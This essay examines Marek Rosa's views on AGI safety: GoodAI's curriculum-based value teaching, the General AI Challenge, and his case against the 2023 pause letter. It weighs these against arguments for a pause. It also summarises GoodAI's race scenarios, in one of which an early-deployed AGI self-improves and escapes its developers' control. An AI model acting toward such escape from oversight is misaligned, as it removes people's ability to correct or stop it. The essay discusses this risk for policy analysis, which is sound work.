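# Marek Rosa on AGI safety: teaching values, human control and the case against a pause

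## Who Marek Rosa is and what the safety view consists of

Marek Rosa is a video game developer and entrepreneur in Prague. He runs the game studio Keen Software House and the research company GoodAI, which set out to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), an AI that can learn any kind of task a person can. In interviews and short posts since about 2016, Rosa has argued that people can make such a system safe by teaching it step by step, much as they teach a child, and that holding back its development would be a mistake.

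Rosa deliberately made games before turning to AI. In a February 2017 essay, *The 5 Million Dollar General AI Challenge is a Path to Human-level AI*, he recalled wanting since childhood to make games and to build a human-level AI. He reasoned that a hit game could pay for AI research, and that the opposite route made no sense. He started Keen Software House in 2010. Its hit, Space Engineers, is a sandbox game in which players design, build and maintain ships and stations in space. It had sold more than five million copies by May 2024.

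GoodAI began in January 2014 as a project inside the game studio. Rosa (2016) dates its public announcement to 7 July 2015, which is why some articles give 2015 as the founding year. Rosa put $10 million of his own money into it. He told Forbes that by April 2023 GoodAI had spent that money and he had added another two to four million. GoodAI republished the interview in English as *Forbes Interview with Marek Rosa* (2023).

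Rosa argues against a pause, and his company's mission statement has called for speed for most of the company's existence. In May 2024, under the manifesto *Society for Resilient Civilization* (2024), he gave the mission as developing AGI "as fast as possible" to help humanity and understand the universe. The 2016 post has almost the same sentence. In the 2017 essay, he justifies the hurry by describing AI as a tool that makes every other tool work better. A general AI could improve medicine, for example, while medical progress will not produce a general AI. He concludes that each day without one is another day of struggling with problems it might solve.

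### From a school to drones

GoodAI has changed direction several times. Its first big programme was the School for AI, a simulated environment where an AI would learn tasks in a set order, each building on the last. GoodAI's timeline dates the programme to January 2016. In February 2017 the company also launched the General AI Challenge and pledged $5 million in prizes over several years for outside researchers.

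Then came Badger, an architecture that Rosa, Afanasjeva and colleagues (2019) set out in *BADGER*. An ordinary neural network learns when training changes its weights, the numbers that determine what it does with an input. A Badger agent is a crowd of "experts". All of them run the same small network, and each has its own private memory. Learning happens at two levels:

- In the outer loop, training runs the whole agent through many different environments and adjusts the shared network so that agents adapt quickly to new tasks. Then the network's weights stay fixed for good.
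- In the inner loop, the agent meets a new task. The experts send each other messages and update their memories, and whatever the agent learns during its lifetime sits in those memories.

Rosa compares the shared network to DNA, the outer loop to evolution and the inner loop to one animal's life. An advantage of the design is that the agent can grow by adding copies of the same expert, without retraining. But identical experts with identical memories and inputs would all do the same thing, so the researchers had to make them differ, for example by starting each from a random state.

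The paper reported early signs that the approach generalizes and scales, and included a disclaimer that the work was preliminary. Three years later, in *Marek Rosa* (2022), an interview with prg.ai, which covers the Czech AI scene, Rosa said that Badger had not yet produced practical results. He said the harshest criticism was that GoodAI had not shown it to be more efficient than the alternatives.

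By then the company was already turning to language models, the kind of AI behind ChatGPT. It used them to run characters in a game, later named AI People. In Rosa's favourite example, from the Forbes interview, a player tells a character that her husband kissed another woman. She confronts him and ends up chasing him with a frying pan, and nobody scripted any of it. On another run the husband may talk his way out of it, and she goes after the player instead. Rosa also had an older, safety-related reason for using games. He had told The Next Web, a technology news site, that a game suits the "childhood" stages of an AI because its mistakes there have almost no consequences.

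GoodAI's latest project is on drones. In *Prometheus* (2025), Rosa described two prototypes, built by four engineers in four months, that fly indoors without a pilot or GPS. A language model receives the goal and a text description of the camera's view, and outputs commands such as "take off" or "move to this point", which separate software on the drone carries out. In November 2025 the model still ran in the cloud, but GoodAI planned to move it on board. GoodAI (2026) announced a second prototype in June 2026 and was looking for fire brigades, inspection firms and security companies to try it. On its project page, *Prometheus*, the company also states that the project is open to defence uses that fit European security and democratic values. This is in slight tension with Rosa's warning, in a 2017 interview, about cheap autonomous drones carrying explosives, though GoodAI's examples of defence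 work mostly involve logistics.

### The ten-year clock

GoodAI's early roadmap put its goals as little as ten years away, according to the interviewer in Radio Prague's *GoodAI's Marek Rosa Part 1*, which is undated but evidently from 2016. The company hung a countdown clock in its office. When Rosa wrote the February 2017 essay, the clock stood at 3,482 days and 11 hours, which puts zero at about the start of September 2026. The clock was meant to keep the team focused, and Rosa did not treat it as a real prediction. He wrote in the same essay that he did not know how long it would take. It could be 3 years or 30, he said, but it would happen this century.

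In 2023, Rosa told Forbes he thought GoodAI could still meet the deadline, thanks to GPT systems "that we didn't invent". Around the deadline, his blog, *Marek's Dev Diary*, was about games. The entry for 3 September 2026 covers enemy behavior and spaceship decorations in Space Engineers 2, and those for 29 October, 12 November and 26 November are also about games. His biography on the blog lists his current work as Space Engineers 2, its engine, AI People, and autonomous agents in games or drones. The diary contains no new statement on AI risk, so the view described here is one that Rosa developed mostly in 2017 and has partly restated since.

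### Four terms

Rosa usually calls AGI "general AI". In the 2022 interview he defined it by contrast with narrow AI, which the developer trains for a task known in advance. With general AI, the developer does not know what the task will be. A dishwasher is narrow in this sense, whereas a good new flatmate can wash the dishes and also work out how to fix the boiler or calm down the neighbour without having been prepared for either.

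*Alignment* is the problem of making an AI pursue what people intend or value. Suppose someone tells a household robot to clear the living-room floor, and it throws away the children's toys. The robot followed the instruction literally, but it was misaligned because the person also wanted to keep the toys.

*Value learning* is one way to address that problem. The AI acquires values from teaching, examples or feedback, so its makers do not have to write them all down as rules. Most children learn to share this way. They watch other people share, get told off when they grab, and eventually share with a child they have never met, in a situation nobody taught them about.

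*Controllability* is the degree to which people can direct, correct, restrain or switch off an AI. It is like the second brake pedal in a driving instructor's car, which doesn't make the learner a better driver but lets the instructor stop the car when the teaching hasn't worked yet. The pedal only helps if the instructor notices the problem in time and the pedal still works.

Teaching an AI good values and being able to stop it are easy to conflate, and Rosa often conflates them. A well-taught AI might never need to be stopped, and a badly taught one might still be tolerable if people could reliably stop it. Someone who doubts that teaching will work has to rely much more on being able to stop the AI.

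### The safety view in four claims

Rosa's view consists of four claims: people can teach an AI values as they teach a child, the AI will carry its creator's values, it should remain a tool that extends human ability, and nobody should postpone its development without reason. He states them most fully in an interview with the technology magazine Red Herring. The interview is undated, but it refers to the previous week's open letter to the UN about autonomous weapons, which places it in late August 2017.

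**People can teach an AI values as they teach a child.** *GoodAI*, published by the AI news site Synced on 30 August 2017, reports that Rosa expected a general AI to learn new skills as children do at school, building on what it could already do. In the February 2017 essay, Rosa applied teaching to values as well. He wrote that the School for AI would give GoodAI more say over which behaviours an AI picks up, and would let it teach "positive human biases" that help with alignment. He told Red Herring that the algorithms for an AI that could learn such values and keep them were still missing.

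"General AI will have the values of its creator", Rosa said in the Red Herring interview. This is best read as meaning that a well-meaning developer will at least try to give the AI good values, and a "villain" will not. Taken literally, the statement is too strong, and Rosa cannot have meant that values pass over automatically, because a few sentences later he warned against deploying a powerful AI before testing whether its makers "got the safety and the values right". GoodAI's later history complicates even the reading about developers' intentions. A company that trains its own AI from scratch in its own school is clearly the creator, but one that builds game characters on GPT is working with whatever values OpenAI's training left in the model, plus its own instructions.

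**AI should remain a tool that extends human ability.** Rosa told Red Herring that AI should be something people use, or an addition to their own intelligence, and not a separate species. Synced summarized the same idea by comparing AI to a car, which gets people somewhere faster without overriding what they want. Of Rosa's claims, this one recurs most clearly in later material, since the 2024 manifesto also describes AI as a tool that can empower people. But the claim is about what AI should be, and it does not explain what would keep a very capable AI in that role. Rosa had told Radio Prague that the long-term goal was an AI whose skills go beyond human ones. GoodAI's drone page now has the slogan that its drones "stop being tools and start being teammates". A slogan is weak evidence of the company's views, and the same page says that a human stays in command while the swarm does the flying.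 Still, a machine that plans its own way to a goal is less clearly a tool than a car is.

**Nobody should postpone the development of AGI without reason.** Rosa also said this in Red Herring, and he tied it to the point about creators. He argued that the best way to make sure well-meaning people build AGI first is to work hard on both algorithms and safety, and not to delay without reason. That leaves room for justified delay, and he did ask developers to resist pressure from competition and the market to deploy too early. He was blunter in the 2023 Forbes interview, where he dismissed calls to slow down as foolish.

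The claims depend on each other. If people can teach an AGI values, it matters a great deal who does the teaching, and a delay by careful developers could leave that job to careless ones. Without the first claim, being first is worth less, because a well-meaning creator who cannot pass on good values has much less of a safety advantage over a bad one.

### Interviews, posts and a manifesto

Most of this comes from interviews, in which journalists chose the questions and Rosa answered in a paragraph or two. The Forbes interview is translated from Slovak, and Synced gives the car comparison in its own words, not as a quotation. One of the longer conversations, which Danaylov (2017) published as *GoodAI CEO Marek Rosa on the General AI Challenge*, is from March 2017. It lasts 80 minutes and covers topics from the direction of the universe to "the hard problem of creating Good AI". Rosa's own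 writing on the subject consists of short posts, the 2017 essay and the 2024 manifesto, which is more about society than about how to build a safe machine.

Rosa does not appear to have published a systematic account of which values to teach an AI and how to check that it has really learned them. The closest thing is a short list of open questions in the 2017 essay. Rosa asks how people can make sure that a system that keeps improving itself stays on a good path, and that it amplifies human intelligence rather than replacing it with goals nobody predicted. Rosa also asks whether people can postpone or stop the system's self-improvement once it has started. Critics of the whole approach ask similar questions, and the essay leaves them unanswered.

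He did try to get other people to work on them. GoodAI founded the AI Roadmap Institute in 2016, which was meant to collect and compare plans for reaching general AI. Aarhus University's *Marek Rosa, GoodAI, CZ*, the abstract of a talk from that year, mentions a separate category of roadmaps for keeping humanity safe. In January 2018 the General AI Challenge opened a round on the AI race, in which developers competing to be first might neglect safety.

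## Rosa's case for teaching an AI its skills and values

Rosa argues for teaching an AI first on grounds of speed, with safety as a further benefit. In *A Framework for Searching for General Artificial Intelligence* (2016), Rosa and Jan Feyereisl, who was a researcher at GoodAI, define intelligence as a tool for solving problems and treat problem-solving as a search through possible solutions. Most interesting problems have far too many candidate solutions to try one by one, so an intelligent system needs shortcuts, which they call skills. They define a skill as any assumption about a problem that narrows the search and steers it in a more promising direction. This is much broader than the everyday meaning, since it covers rules of thumb and biases as well as abilities such as adding numbers and opening doors.

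Programmers hard-code some of these skills, which Rosa and Feyereisl call intrinsic, and the AI learns the others from experience. Similarly, evolution gave people some very general predispositions, and they learn most of the rest from their parents and society. Hard-coding everything would not work, because a general AI has to cope with situations its programmers did not foresee. But an AI that had to discover everything for itself would learn very slowly, so a teacher helps it.

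Rosa and Feyereisl give the example of a newborn child who has to get to the airport. She has almost no chance of finding out how by trying things at random. With gradual learning, she first learns to crawl, then to walk and then to open doors, so each step is small and builds on the one before. Guided learning means that a teacher chooses what she should learn and in what order. Her parents can do this without knowing that she will one day need to catch a plane, just as developers can teach an AI general skills without giving it one overriding goal at the start.

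Rosa and Feyereisl argue that a well-taught AI given a goal will probably use the skills it already has, because inventing a new strategy is harder. The child in their example will walk to the airport rather than try to learn to fly. They conclude that teaching could make an AI less likely to find a harmful strategy than a system that learns by pursuing a single objective. A teacher can also keep the AI from exploring areas that people already know to be dangerous.

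This is plausible, but Rosa and Feyereisl offer no experiment to support it. They also acknowledge a drawback, using the example of the flying child again. Flying might be the better skill, but she may never discover it because she walks every time. An AI that sticks to its lessons is more predictable but less inventive. GoodAI wanted an AI that would solve problems people cannot, and such an AI would have to go beyond its lessons at some point.

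### The School for AI

GoodAI turned the idea into software. Rosa (2016), in *GoodAI Releases School for AI*, announced a version that anyone could download as part of Brain Simulator, the company's program for designing AI systems. This version had two 2D worlds and a simple 3D one, in which an agent could move around, shift its focus and handle objects. Each task was supposed to teach or test one new skill, such as detecting objects, classifying colours or finding a path, and a collection of tasks made up a curriculum. The software tested the agent and generated new material during learning, with no separate exam, so a fast learner could move on sooner.

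GoodAI's *School for AI* page gives the procedure in three steps:

1. The researchers design a set of learning tasks, the curriculum.
2. They train the AI on those tasks.
3. They look at how well the AI did and use the results to improve both the curriculum and the hard-coded skills.

The last step covers both the curriculum and the AI's architecture because either can cause a failure. If an agent gets lost in a maze, the curriculum may have left out an earlier lesson, or the agent may lack something built in, such as a good enough memory. Rosa and Feyereisl describe a trade-off between working on the curriculum and the architecture, and they look for the combination that takes the least effort overall.

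GoodAI considers a curriculum good if it quickly enables the AI to learn on its own, takes little effort to create, and needs as few hard-coded skills as possible. These criteria all concern saving time or work, not how the AI behaves towards people.

Rosa and Feyereisl divide the AI's development into five stages:

- **Stage 0:** Nobody has written any code yet.
- **Stage 1:** The AI has learned nothing, but it has some intrinsic skills, including the ability to acquire new skills gradually and reuse them.
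- **Stage 2:** A teacher uses an error signal to train the AI in simple general skills, including a simple language and how the world works. The AI mostly copies the teacher and explores very little.
- **Stage 3:** The AI understands language well enough for the teacher to give instructions and feedback in words, so it seldom needs the hardwired signal. It learns complex skills and explores more by itself.
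- **Stage 4:** The AI matches most humans, and people can direct it toward any goal. When nobody needs it, it keeps learning, and it goes on improving itself until it surpasses human abilities.

Rosa (2016) wrote in *GoodAI Framework + R&D Roadmap Now Available for Public Review* that researchers could not skip to an ability in the middle of the company's list of skills, because each skill is a stepping stone to the next. The move from stage 2 to stage 3 is the delicate step for safety. Rosa told Synced that reward and punishment are "rudimentary signals" for steering an agent, and the plan was to phase them out. But Rosa and Feyereisl admit they have no guarantee that the AI will keep working as expected afterwards.

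GoodAI was a long way from having to worry about that. In August 2017, Synced placed it between stages 0 and 1, before the stage at which teaching starts. GoodAI had also run into the more basic problem of how to explain a task to an AI that understands no language, so it wanted to teach language as early as possible.

### A later task that reuses an earlier skill

Some of the clearest examples of a curriculum come from Facebook. Baroni, Joulin and colleagues (2017), in *CommAI*, designed a set of small text puzzles, which GoodAI then used in the first round of its General AI Challenge. In the simplest kind, a program gives the learner a description and a string of letters, and the learner has to answer whether the string fits. In these three puzzles the right answer is "true":

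| Description | String | What the learner has to do |
|---|---|---|
| AB | ABAB | Remember one chunk and check that the string just repeats it |
| AB or CD | ABAB | Remember two chunks and accept any mixture of them |
| AB and CF | ABCFABAB | Remember two chunks and check that both appear |

A learner that has mastered the first two kinds of puzzle can already separate the description from the string, hold two chunks in memory and look for them. To solve "AB and CF", it only has to learn to check that it has found every chunk in the description. (The string ABAB would now fail, because CF is missing.) A learner that starts with "AB and CF" has to learn all of this at once.

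Baroni and colleagues guessed that the machine learning of the time would need astronomical numbers of examples to solve their puzzles. GoodAI also thought the puzzles were too hard to start with, so it added a series of simpler "micro-tasks" to come before them.

Even those tasks were hard for people. In one of the simplest, the agent has to keep replying with a single character, which the program picks at random at the start, but nobody explains this to the agent. Frank Buss, a programmer who tried the task, wrote that he could not solve it until he read the code. His comment appears under the launch announcement by Rosa (2017), *First round of General AI Challenge just launched*. Martin Poliak of GoodAI replied that some of the company's human testers had not got through the initial tasks either, although no task remained unsolved. He wrote that the more advanced tasks were easier for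 humans because of the biases they bring with them. This rather supports Rosa's point about prior skills, since an AI that starts from nothing has no such help.

### The first round of the Challenge

The round opened on 15 February 2017 with $50,000 in prizes, and entrants had six months to build an agent. *General AI Challenge Round One* (Feyereisl, Nikl and colleagues, 2017) describes the format. At each step, the program running the tasks sends the agent one byte of data (about one character) and a reward of −1, 0 or 1. The agent sends one byte back. It isn't told when one task ends and another begins.

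Under the default settings in the General AI Challenge code, an agent passes one instance of a micro-task by giving ten correct answers in a row within a time limit, and a wrong answer resets the count to zero. The agent must then pass new instances of the same task before it can move on.

The main prize was for the agent that completed a secret curriculum in the fewest steps, within 24 hours. Feyereisl and colleagues also wanted evidence that the agent had learned gradually, so they set two further conditions. The first compares an agent that has already learned tasks 1 and 2 with the same agent starting fresh:

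steps for task 3 after tasks 1 and 2 < steps for task 3 from scratch

If an agent needs 1,000 steps to learn the third task from scratch, for instance, it might need only 400 after the first two. The second condition is about forgetting, since neural networks often lose an old skill when they learn a new one:

steps for task 2 after tasks 1, 2 and 3 ≤ *c* × steps for task 2 after tasks 1 and 2

Here *c* is a constant that depends on the agent. Learning the third task should not make the agent much slower at the second. Both conditions are fairly loose. Feyereisl and colleagues concede that meeting the first does not guarantee that gradual learning has taken place. They do not fix *c*, and a large value would allow a lot of forgetting.

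These details did not affect the prizes. *Results and Evaluation for Gradual Learning Round of the General AI Challenge* (Rosa, 2017) reports that more than 500 people from 56 countries registered. GoodAI received 13 submissions, including eight agents it could test. Its *Gradual learning* results page reports that none of them completed the curriculum. The best came close to solving 25% of the tasks, and some submissions used all of their 24 hours on the first task. GoodAI had made the secret tasks considerably harder by adding a "scrambler", which was intended to encourage general solutions.

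The $30,000 for the best agents therefore went unpaid. Another $20,000 was available for the most promising ideas, but the jury chose no winner there either and split the $7,000 second prize among four finalists: a former NASA astronaut, a software engineer, a physicist and an AI researcher. GoodAI said it would run the gradual learning round again in 2018, but its *Round results* page lists only this round and the later one on the AI race, so the second attempt probably never happened.

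The result is weak evidence about whether gradual learning is possible, because the sample was only eight agents and one finalist had built his in about 150 hours of evenings and weekends. But the Challenge did fail to find the kind of learner the School needed.

Buss also expected that designing a series of micro-tasks to teach a hard skill would be more difficult than developing the AI itself. Poliak agreed that the right curriculum was half of the problem, and said that GoodAI did not yet have one that led up to its own hardest examples. Rosa and Feyereisl had listed a similar risk in 2016, that the approach could demand more human supervision than is feasible. I expect this problem to be worse for values, if only because it is much less clear what the micro-tasks for honesty would be.

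### How values would enter

In the framework, a value is a kind of skill. Rosa and Feyereisl write that a skill can also be a bias, which restricts behaviour. The rule "don't steal" narrows the search for ways to get a bicycle, as does the fact that shops sell bicycles. This helps explain why Rosa moves easily between teaching skills and teaching values. In an interview with the Center for Data Innovation, a think tank on data policy, he said GoodAI also planned to include ethics and empathy in the lessons, and to look for a way to get AIs to understand human values and care about them.

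In 2017 Rosa told Red Herring that the right algorithms were still missing. He said they would have to acquire new skills without forgetting old ones, build on prior knowledge, and recombine abilities to deal with unseen problems. This is almost exactly what the Challenge had asked for. An AI that forgets how to check for "AB" when it learns "AB and CF" would presumably be just as likely to forget a lesson about honesty.

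An article published by the Russian International Affairs Council also puts gradual learning before values. It adds that limiting an AI to today's values would be unwise because the AI might discover better ones, so people should aim to put it on the right "value learning trajectory". This is much harder than teaching a child to share, because the teacher would have to tell whether a change in the AI's values was an improvement or a corruption, and could not do so just by checking whether the AI still agrees with the teacher.

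None of GoodAI's published tasks taught an AI values or tested whether it had them. In December 2015, Rosa previewed a first roadmap with games such as Pong and Mastermind, and left "goal alignment (safety, ethics)" for later roadmaps. The School's tasks a year later were about things like colours and paths, and the Challenge's were text puzzles. Rosa and Feyereisl planned a safety roadmap but kept it separate from the curriculum.

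Starting with skills was reasonable, since an AI cannot respect other people's property before it can recognize objects and owners. But values need a different kind of test. In a path-finding task, for example, the shortest route to the exit might run through someone's vegetable garden. A teacher testing the skill would check whether the agent reaches the exit, while a teacher testing the value would have to check whether it goes around the garden even when there is no penalty for trampling the vegetables. The Challenge had no tasks like this, and agents earned rewards for right answers regardless of how they reached them.

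### What language models changed

GoodAI then moved to language models, which had already done most of their learning elsewhere, by predicting enormous amounts of text, before a company like GoodAI gave them a character to play or a drone to direct. GoodAI's blog lists an October 2022 piece in which Rosa considers how game developers could use these models.

This solved the School's language problem, because a user can now explain a task in a sentence. It also weakened the argument from speed. Rosa and Feyereisl had called it infeasible to learn all skills at once, but pre-training comes fairly close to doing that, without a teacher to put the lessons in order, such as crawling before walking. Some of the curriculum idea survives, since developers usually follow pre-training with examples of good answers and feedback on the model's behaviour. But the model gets this guidance only after it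 has learned a huge range of skills.

Pre-training weakens the safety argument more. That argument relied on a teacher who had chosen the AI's skills and could expect the AI to fall back on them. A pre-trained model has learned how to comfort people and how to swindle them without anyone planning to teach it either. Its later teachers can discourage swindling, but they are more like an employer with a new recruit than the parent in Rosa's analogy.

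Language models make Rosa's plan easier in one respect. The School would have had to start with colours and mazes and build up to an idea like fairness, whereas a language model has already been trained on many arguments about what is fair, so a teacher can discuss a hard case with it on the first day. But understanding what people mean by fairness is still a skill in the framework's sense, and someone who wants to cheat people needs it too. Rosa does not appear to have published a revised curriculum that deals with the difference.

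## Rosa's case against a pause, and the case for one

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on risks from powerful technologies, published an open letter. The signatories called on all AI labs to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. They wanted the pause to be public and verifiable and to include every key developer, and they wanted governments to impose a moratorium if the labs would not agree quickly. The institute explained in its *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023) that labs could carry on with other research and people could keep using systems already on the market.

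Forbes asked Rosa about the letter a few weeks later. The interviewer described it as a call for OpenAI to halt AI development, but the letter covered every lab and only one kind of work. Rosa did not correct this, and some of his answers fit a general halt better than the actual proposal. In the English version that GoodAI republished, the magazine describes calls for a slowdown as "silly" in a heading and promises in the introduction to explain why AI is unlikely to kill everyone. Rosa's own phrase, translated from Slovak, was "downright foolish", and he immediately added that people should be careful and regulate sensibly.

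### Rosa's answer to the letter

Rosa said that a six-month delay would not solve anything. In his view, people had been listening to "hysteria" about AI for ten years and it had improved nothing, and theoretical articles would not help either. He argued that developers had to create a system that works, which meant continuing training while paying close attention to testing.

Rosa's case includes the good argument that people learn how to make a machine safe by building and testing it. But the pause would have left plenty to build and test. The signatories wanted researchers to spend the time making existing systems safer and easier to understand. GoodAI was building game characters on top of GPT, and could have continued.

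He also worried about regulation. He said he would not want to take an untested drug, but heavy regulation makes drug development very slow, and he did not want the same for AI. The comparison also supports a pause, because drug companies have to show that a product is safe before they sell it. The signatories wanted labs to meet a similar standard and develop powerful AI systems "only once we are confident that their effects will be positive". The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (thezvi), in *On the FLI AI-Risk Open Letter*, was glad that the letter existed but feared that its burden of proof came close to a ban.

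On extinction, Rosa said that the chance of AI killing everyone was as remote as that of a meteor doing so. He gave no estimate and no direct argument for the comparison. What he did give was a set of reasons why his own agents were not dangerous:

- They could not learn from their mistakes and experiences.
- They were slow, so people could watch what they were doing in real time.
- They lived in a game, where a failure does little harm.

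These are reasons to think the agents of April 2023 were safe, and Rosa did not claim much more for them. He said that agents would surely get faster one day and could then be more dangerous without controls, and that if there were billions of them, nobody would have a chance of controlling them. This is hard to reconcile with the meteor comparison, because progress in engineering does not make a meteor strike more likely.

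Rosa took unemployment more seriously. He said that AI doing people's jobs faster and more cheaply could have "brutal" effects on society and that people needed to prepare, but he did not think a six-month pause would help.

### The worry about a worse creator

Rosa's other argument against delay, which he gave Red Herring in 2017, is that well-meaning developers should not hold back and let a "villain" build AGI first.

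This works only if being first matters a great deal. In *Avoiding the Precipice*, written the same year, Rosa's colleagues Afanasjeva, Feyereisl and others (2017) expected the abilities of the first general AI to grow exponentially, which would make it hard for anyone else to catch up.

Suppose a careful lab is five years from AGI and a reckless lab is six years away. If only the careful lab stops for two years, the reckless one finishes a year ahead. If both stop for two years, the careful lab still finishes first, with two more years to work on safety. So Rosa's argument is strong against stopping alone, but it works against a pause that includes everyone only if the reckless lab would cheat or refuse to join.

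The argument also depends on someone deciding which developers mean well. Rosa said he had no doubts about the intentions of publicly known ones. But a developer who trusts his own intentions more than his rivals' has a reason to hurry, and so do the rivals. In *Against racing to AGI*, Leonard Dung and a co-author dispute the general case for hurrying. They argue that its proponents underestimate the risks, overestimate what the winner gains and neglect the alternatives. They have powerful nations in mind more than small companies in Prague, but their point about risk applies to Rosa's argument as well, because winning is not worth much if the careful lab is likely to lose control of its own AI.

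### The restraints Rosa accepts

Rosa supports some restraint. He told Red Herring that developers should test a powerful AI's safety and values before they deploy it, whereas the 2023 letter was about training. The difference matters if a system can do harm while developers are still training or testing it.

He went further on weapons, signing an open letter to the United Nations that he understood as a call for a ban. In August 2017, 116 founders of robotics and AI companies from 26 countries signed the letter, which was about weapons that choose and attack targets without human control. The press release, which the Future of Life Institute republished as *Killer robots* (2017), called for a ban, but Morris (2017) noted in *Elon Musk and AI Experts Call for Total Ban on Robotic Weapons* that the letter itself was more cautious.

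Rosa gave his reasons in a 2017 blog post, *My view on the recent call to regulate autonomous weapons*. He wrote that engineers cannot yet guarantee that such machines will behave predictably, and that someone could hack or reprogram them. They are also cheap. He put the cost of an army drone at roughly $100, against an average of $2.1 million for each American soldier deployed in Afghanistan, a difference that he said makes the military's choice "rather obvious". He wanted to ban only military robots that decide for themselves whom or what to kill.

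Rosa then dealt with the objection that some countries would ignore a ban. He accepted that some always will, but thought that the others need not copy them. The police, for example, protect people from the mafia without using the mafia's methods of torture and kidnapping. A country that broke the ban might also face economic sanctions.

This is close to how a supporter of a pause would reply to Rosa. Rosa could answer that a country that secretly builds killer drones gains an advantage but others can still defend themselves, whereas a villain with the first AGI might be impossible to stop. That distinction is fair, but it raises the stakes of AGI, which seems inconsistent with his point about the meteor. Rosa was also less sure about the weapons ban than he sounds in the post. Two months later, in *AI Race Avoidance* (2017), he listed it among the open questions and asked what would happen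 if "our enemies" did not follow it.

In the 2024 manifesto, Rosa called for independent controls on high-impact AI projects, both public and private, to guarantee beneficial use and prevent monopoly. He did not say who would run these controls or whether they could stop a project. He also supported open-source projects and offered technological optimism as an antidote to "AI doomism".

The opposition to monopoly complicates the argument from 2017. If the first AGI gives its creator a decisive lead, even a well-meaning winner has a monopoly, at least for a while, and everyone else depends on that creator's goodwill. The manifesto's test for any policy is whether it makes civilization more resilient and maximizes its future options. Rosa presumably thought a pause would fail this test, but a pause that people can lift keeps more options open than an AGI they cannot switch off.

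### GoodAI's work on the AI race

GoodAI wanted to win the race to general AI, but it also took the danger of such a race seriously. On 29 May 2017 its AI Roadmap Institute held a workshop at the company's Prague office on how to keep developers from neglecting safety in order to deploy a general AI sooner. Afanasjeva and colleagues reported several ideas for building trust. For example, rivals could start by cooperating on matters where little money is at stake, and an anonymous "AI safety helpline" could let developers get advice without revealing what they were working on.

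A second workshop followed in Tokyo on 13 October. The participants included Jaan Tallinn of the Future of Life Institute, who later explained on the BBC the reasoning behind the 2023 letter. In their report on the workshop, Rosa, Afanasjeva and Millership wrote that it might be better to manage the race than to avoid it, because competition can focus people and bring out the best solutions. They wanted a world in which it is "okay to come second". They also feared that regulation could overshoot, citing the prohibition of alcohol as a rule that pushed an activity into illegal areas.

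The General AI Challenge then opened a round on the subject, which ran from 18 January to 18 May 2018 with $15,000 in prizes, according to Danaylov (2018), in *GoodAI launches "Solving the AI Race" round of the General AI Challenge*. Anyone could enter by sending a summary of up to two pages. Entries were to be judged on how practical they were and how much they could improve humanity's future, by GoodAI and an advisory board with members from Facebook, Microsoft, Tencent and elsewhere. Six entries won prizes. Proposals in the round included self-regulation by companies, international coordination and ways of managing risk.

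GoodAI's *Roadmapping the AI race to help ensure safe development of AGI* (2018) follows an imaginary company called C1 through three scenarios. In one, C1 creates AGI while its rivals are still racing to finish theirs. It gets anxious, deploys the system before anyone has made sure it is safe, and loses control of it. If the AGI then improves itself too fast for the developers to catch up, humans lose control of the future. If it improves more slowly, the disruption may push C1 and others into a safety consortium that brings the AGI back under control.

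In another scenario, developers do a lot of safety work but keep most of their research private. This can lead to a global alliance, which GoodAI calls "United AI", or to secret projects and even a war between AGIs. In the last scenario, narrow AI gradually develops into AGI, which leaves time to build institutions. Developers don't agree to a pause in any of the three scenarios. GoodAI concluded that collaboration was a key to avoiding the worst outcomes, and that finding incentives to collaborate remained one of the biggest challenges.

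Being ahead and nervous is enough to make C1 lose control, even if its intentions are good. This point, which comes from Rosa's own company, is a serious problem for the view that the world is safer when well-meaning people hurry.

In the Tokyo report, Rosa and his co-authors wrote that race dynamics may develop whatever the actors' motives. One of their examples was actors who want to build transformative AI "as fast as possible to help humanity". GoodAI's mission statement at the time used almost exactly those words, though they do not mention the resemblance.

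The mission and the race work could fit together, since a company can go as fast as possible within limits. But it has to say what the limits are, and Rosa never seems to have named a test result or a warning sign that would make GoodAI stop. This hardly mattered in practice, because GoodAI was spending about $2 million a year and was never close to leading the field, but it would matter a lot for a company in C1's position.

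### The case for a pause

Supporters of a pause start from the fact that "Safety progress takes time", as *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety* puts it. If developers do not have enough time at each stage to make the next generation of AI safe, they will fail, which could destroy humanity. AI can speed up safety research, but the amount of time available still matters even if AI does nearly all of the work.

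The 2023 signatories described an "out-of-control race" to build systems that not even their creators could "understand, predict, or reliably control". They wanted labs and independent experts to use the six-month pause to agree on shared safety protocols that outside experts would audit.

Mowshowitz agreed with Rosa that a six-month pause would have very little direct effect on the pace of progress, but he valued it as practice. He thought labs that had stopped together once would find it easier to do so again when the danger was greater, and that the biggest barrier to coordination was often a lack of faith that others would join in. He also thought training was the right place to intervene, because training a large model is slow and expensive and takes a lot of specialized equipment. It is much harder to control what people do with a model once they have it.

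Mowshowitz collected the objections as well, and he took several of them seriously:

- **Enforcement.** A government that really prevented people from training powerful AI would need very intrusive powers, and the rules could lock in the current leaders. Mowshowitz accepted this, but replied that a voluntary six-month pause needs no such powers. The reply covers only part of the proposal, since the signatories wanted governments to step in if the labs refused.
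- **Rivals.** A pause could cost the leading labs their lead. Mowshowitz thought that a short one would not, because OpenAI and Google could keep collecting data and improving their methods in the meantime. He was less sure about a long one, especially if it might not hold.
- **Stockpiled computing power.** Labs could go on buying chips during a pause and then use them all at once. Progress would come in one big jump, which might be more dangerous than steady improvement. He thought this was a real concern for long pauses but not for one of six months.

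So the short pause was the easiest to defend but would also do the least. Rosa said it would not solve anything, which was roughly right about its direct effects, but he did not address the argument from practice.

### From six months to superintelligence

The labs did not pause, and later proposals are harder to dismiss as too short. In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute published a statement on superintelligence, meaning AI that greatly outperforms people at essentially all mental tasks. According to the institute's press release, the signatories want to prohibit the development of superintelligence until there is "broad scientific consensus that it will be done safely and controllably" and "strong public buy-in". Bloomberg reported in *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025) that they include the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton, Prince Harry and Steve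 Bannon. More than 71,000 people have signed the *Statement on Superintelligence*.

The prohibition has no set end date and would last until its conditions were met. It would not affect today's AI tools, including the sort GoodAI uses in games and drones. But it would cover the last stage of the plan Rosa published in 2016, in which an AI keeps improving itself until it surpasses human abilities.

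By the summer of 2026, more than 1,200 employees of AI labs had signed a statement asking the US government to help build the tools to slow AI development if that became necessary, Fortune (2026) reported. In the same month as the statement, the AI Futures Project, a non-profit research group, proposed delaying superintelligence until 2040, according to Axios' *First look* (2026).

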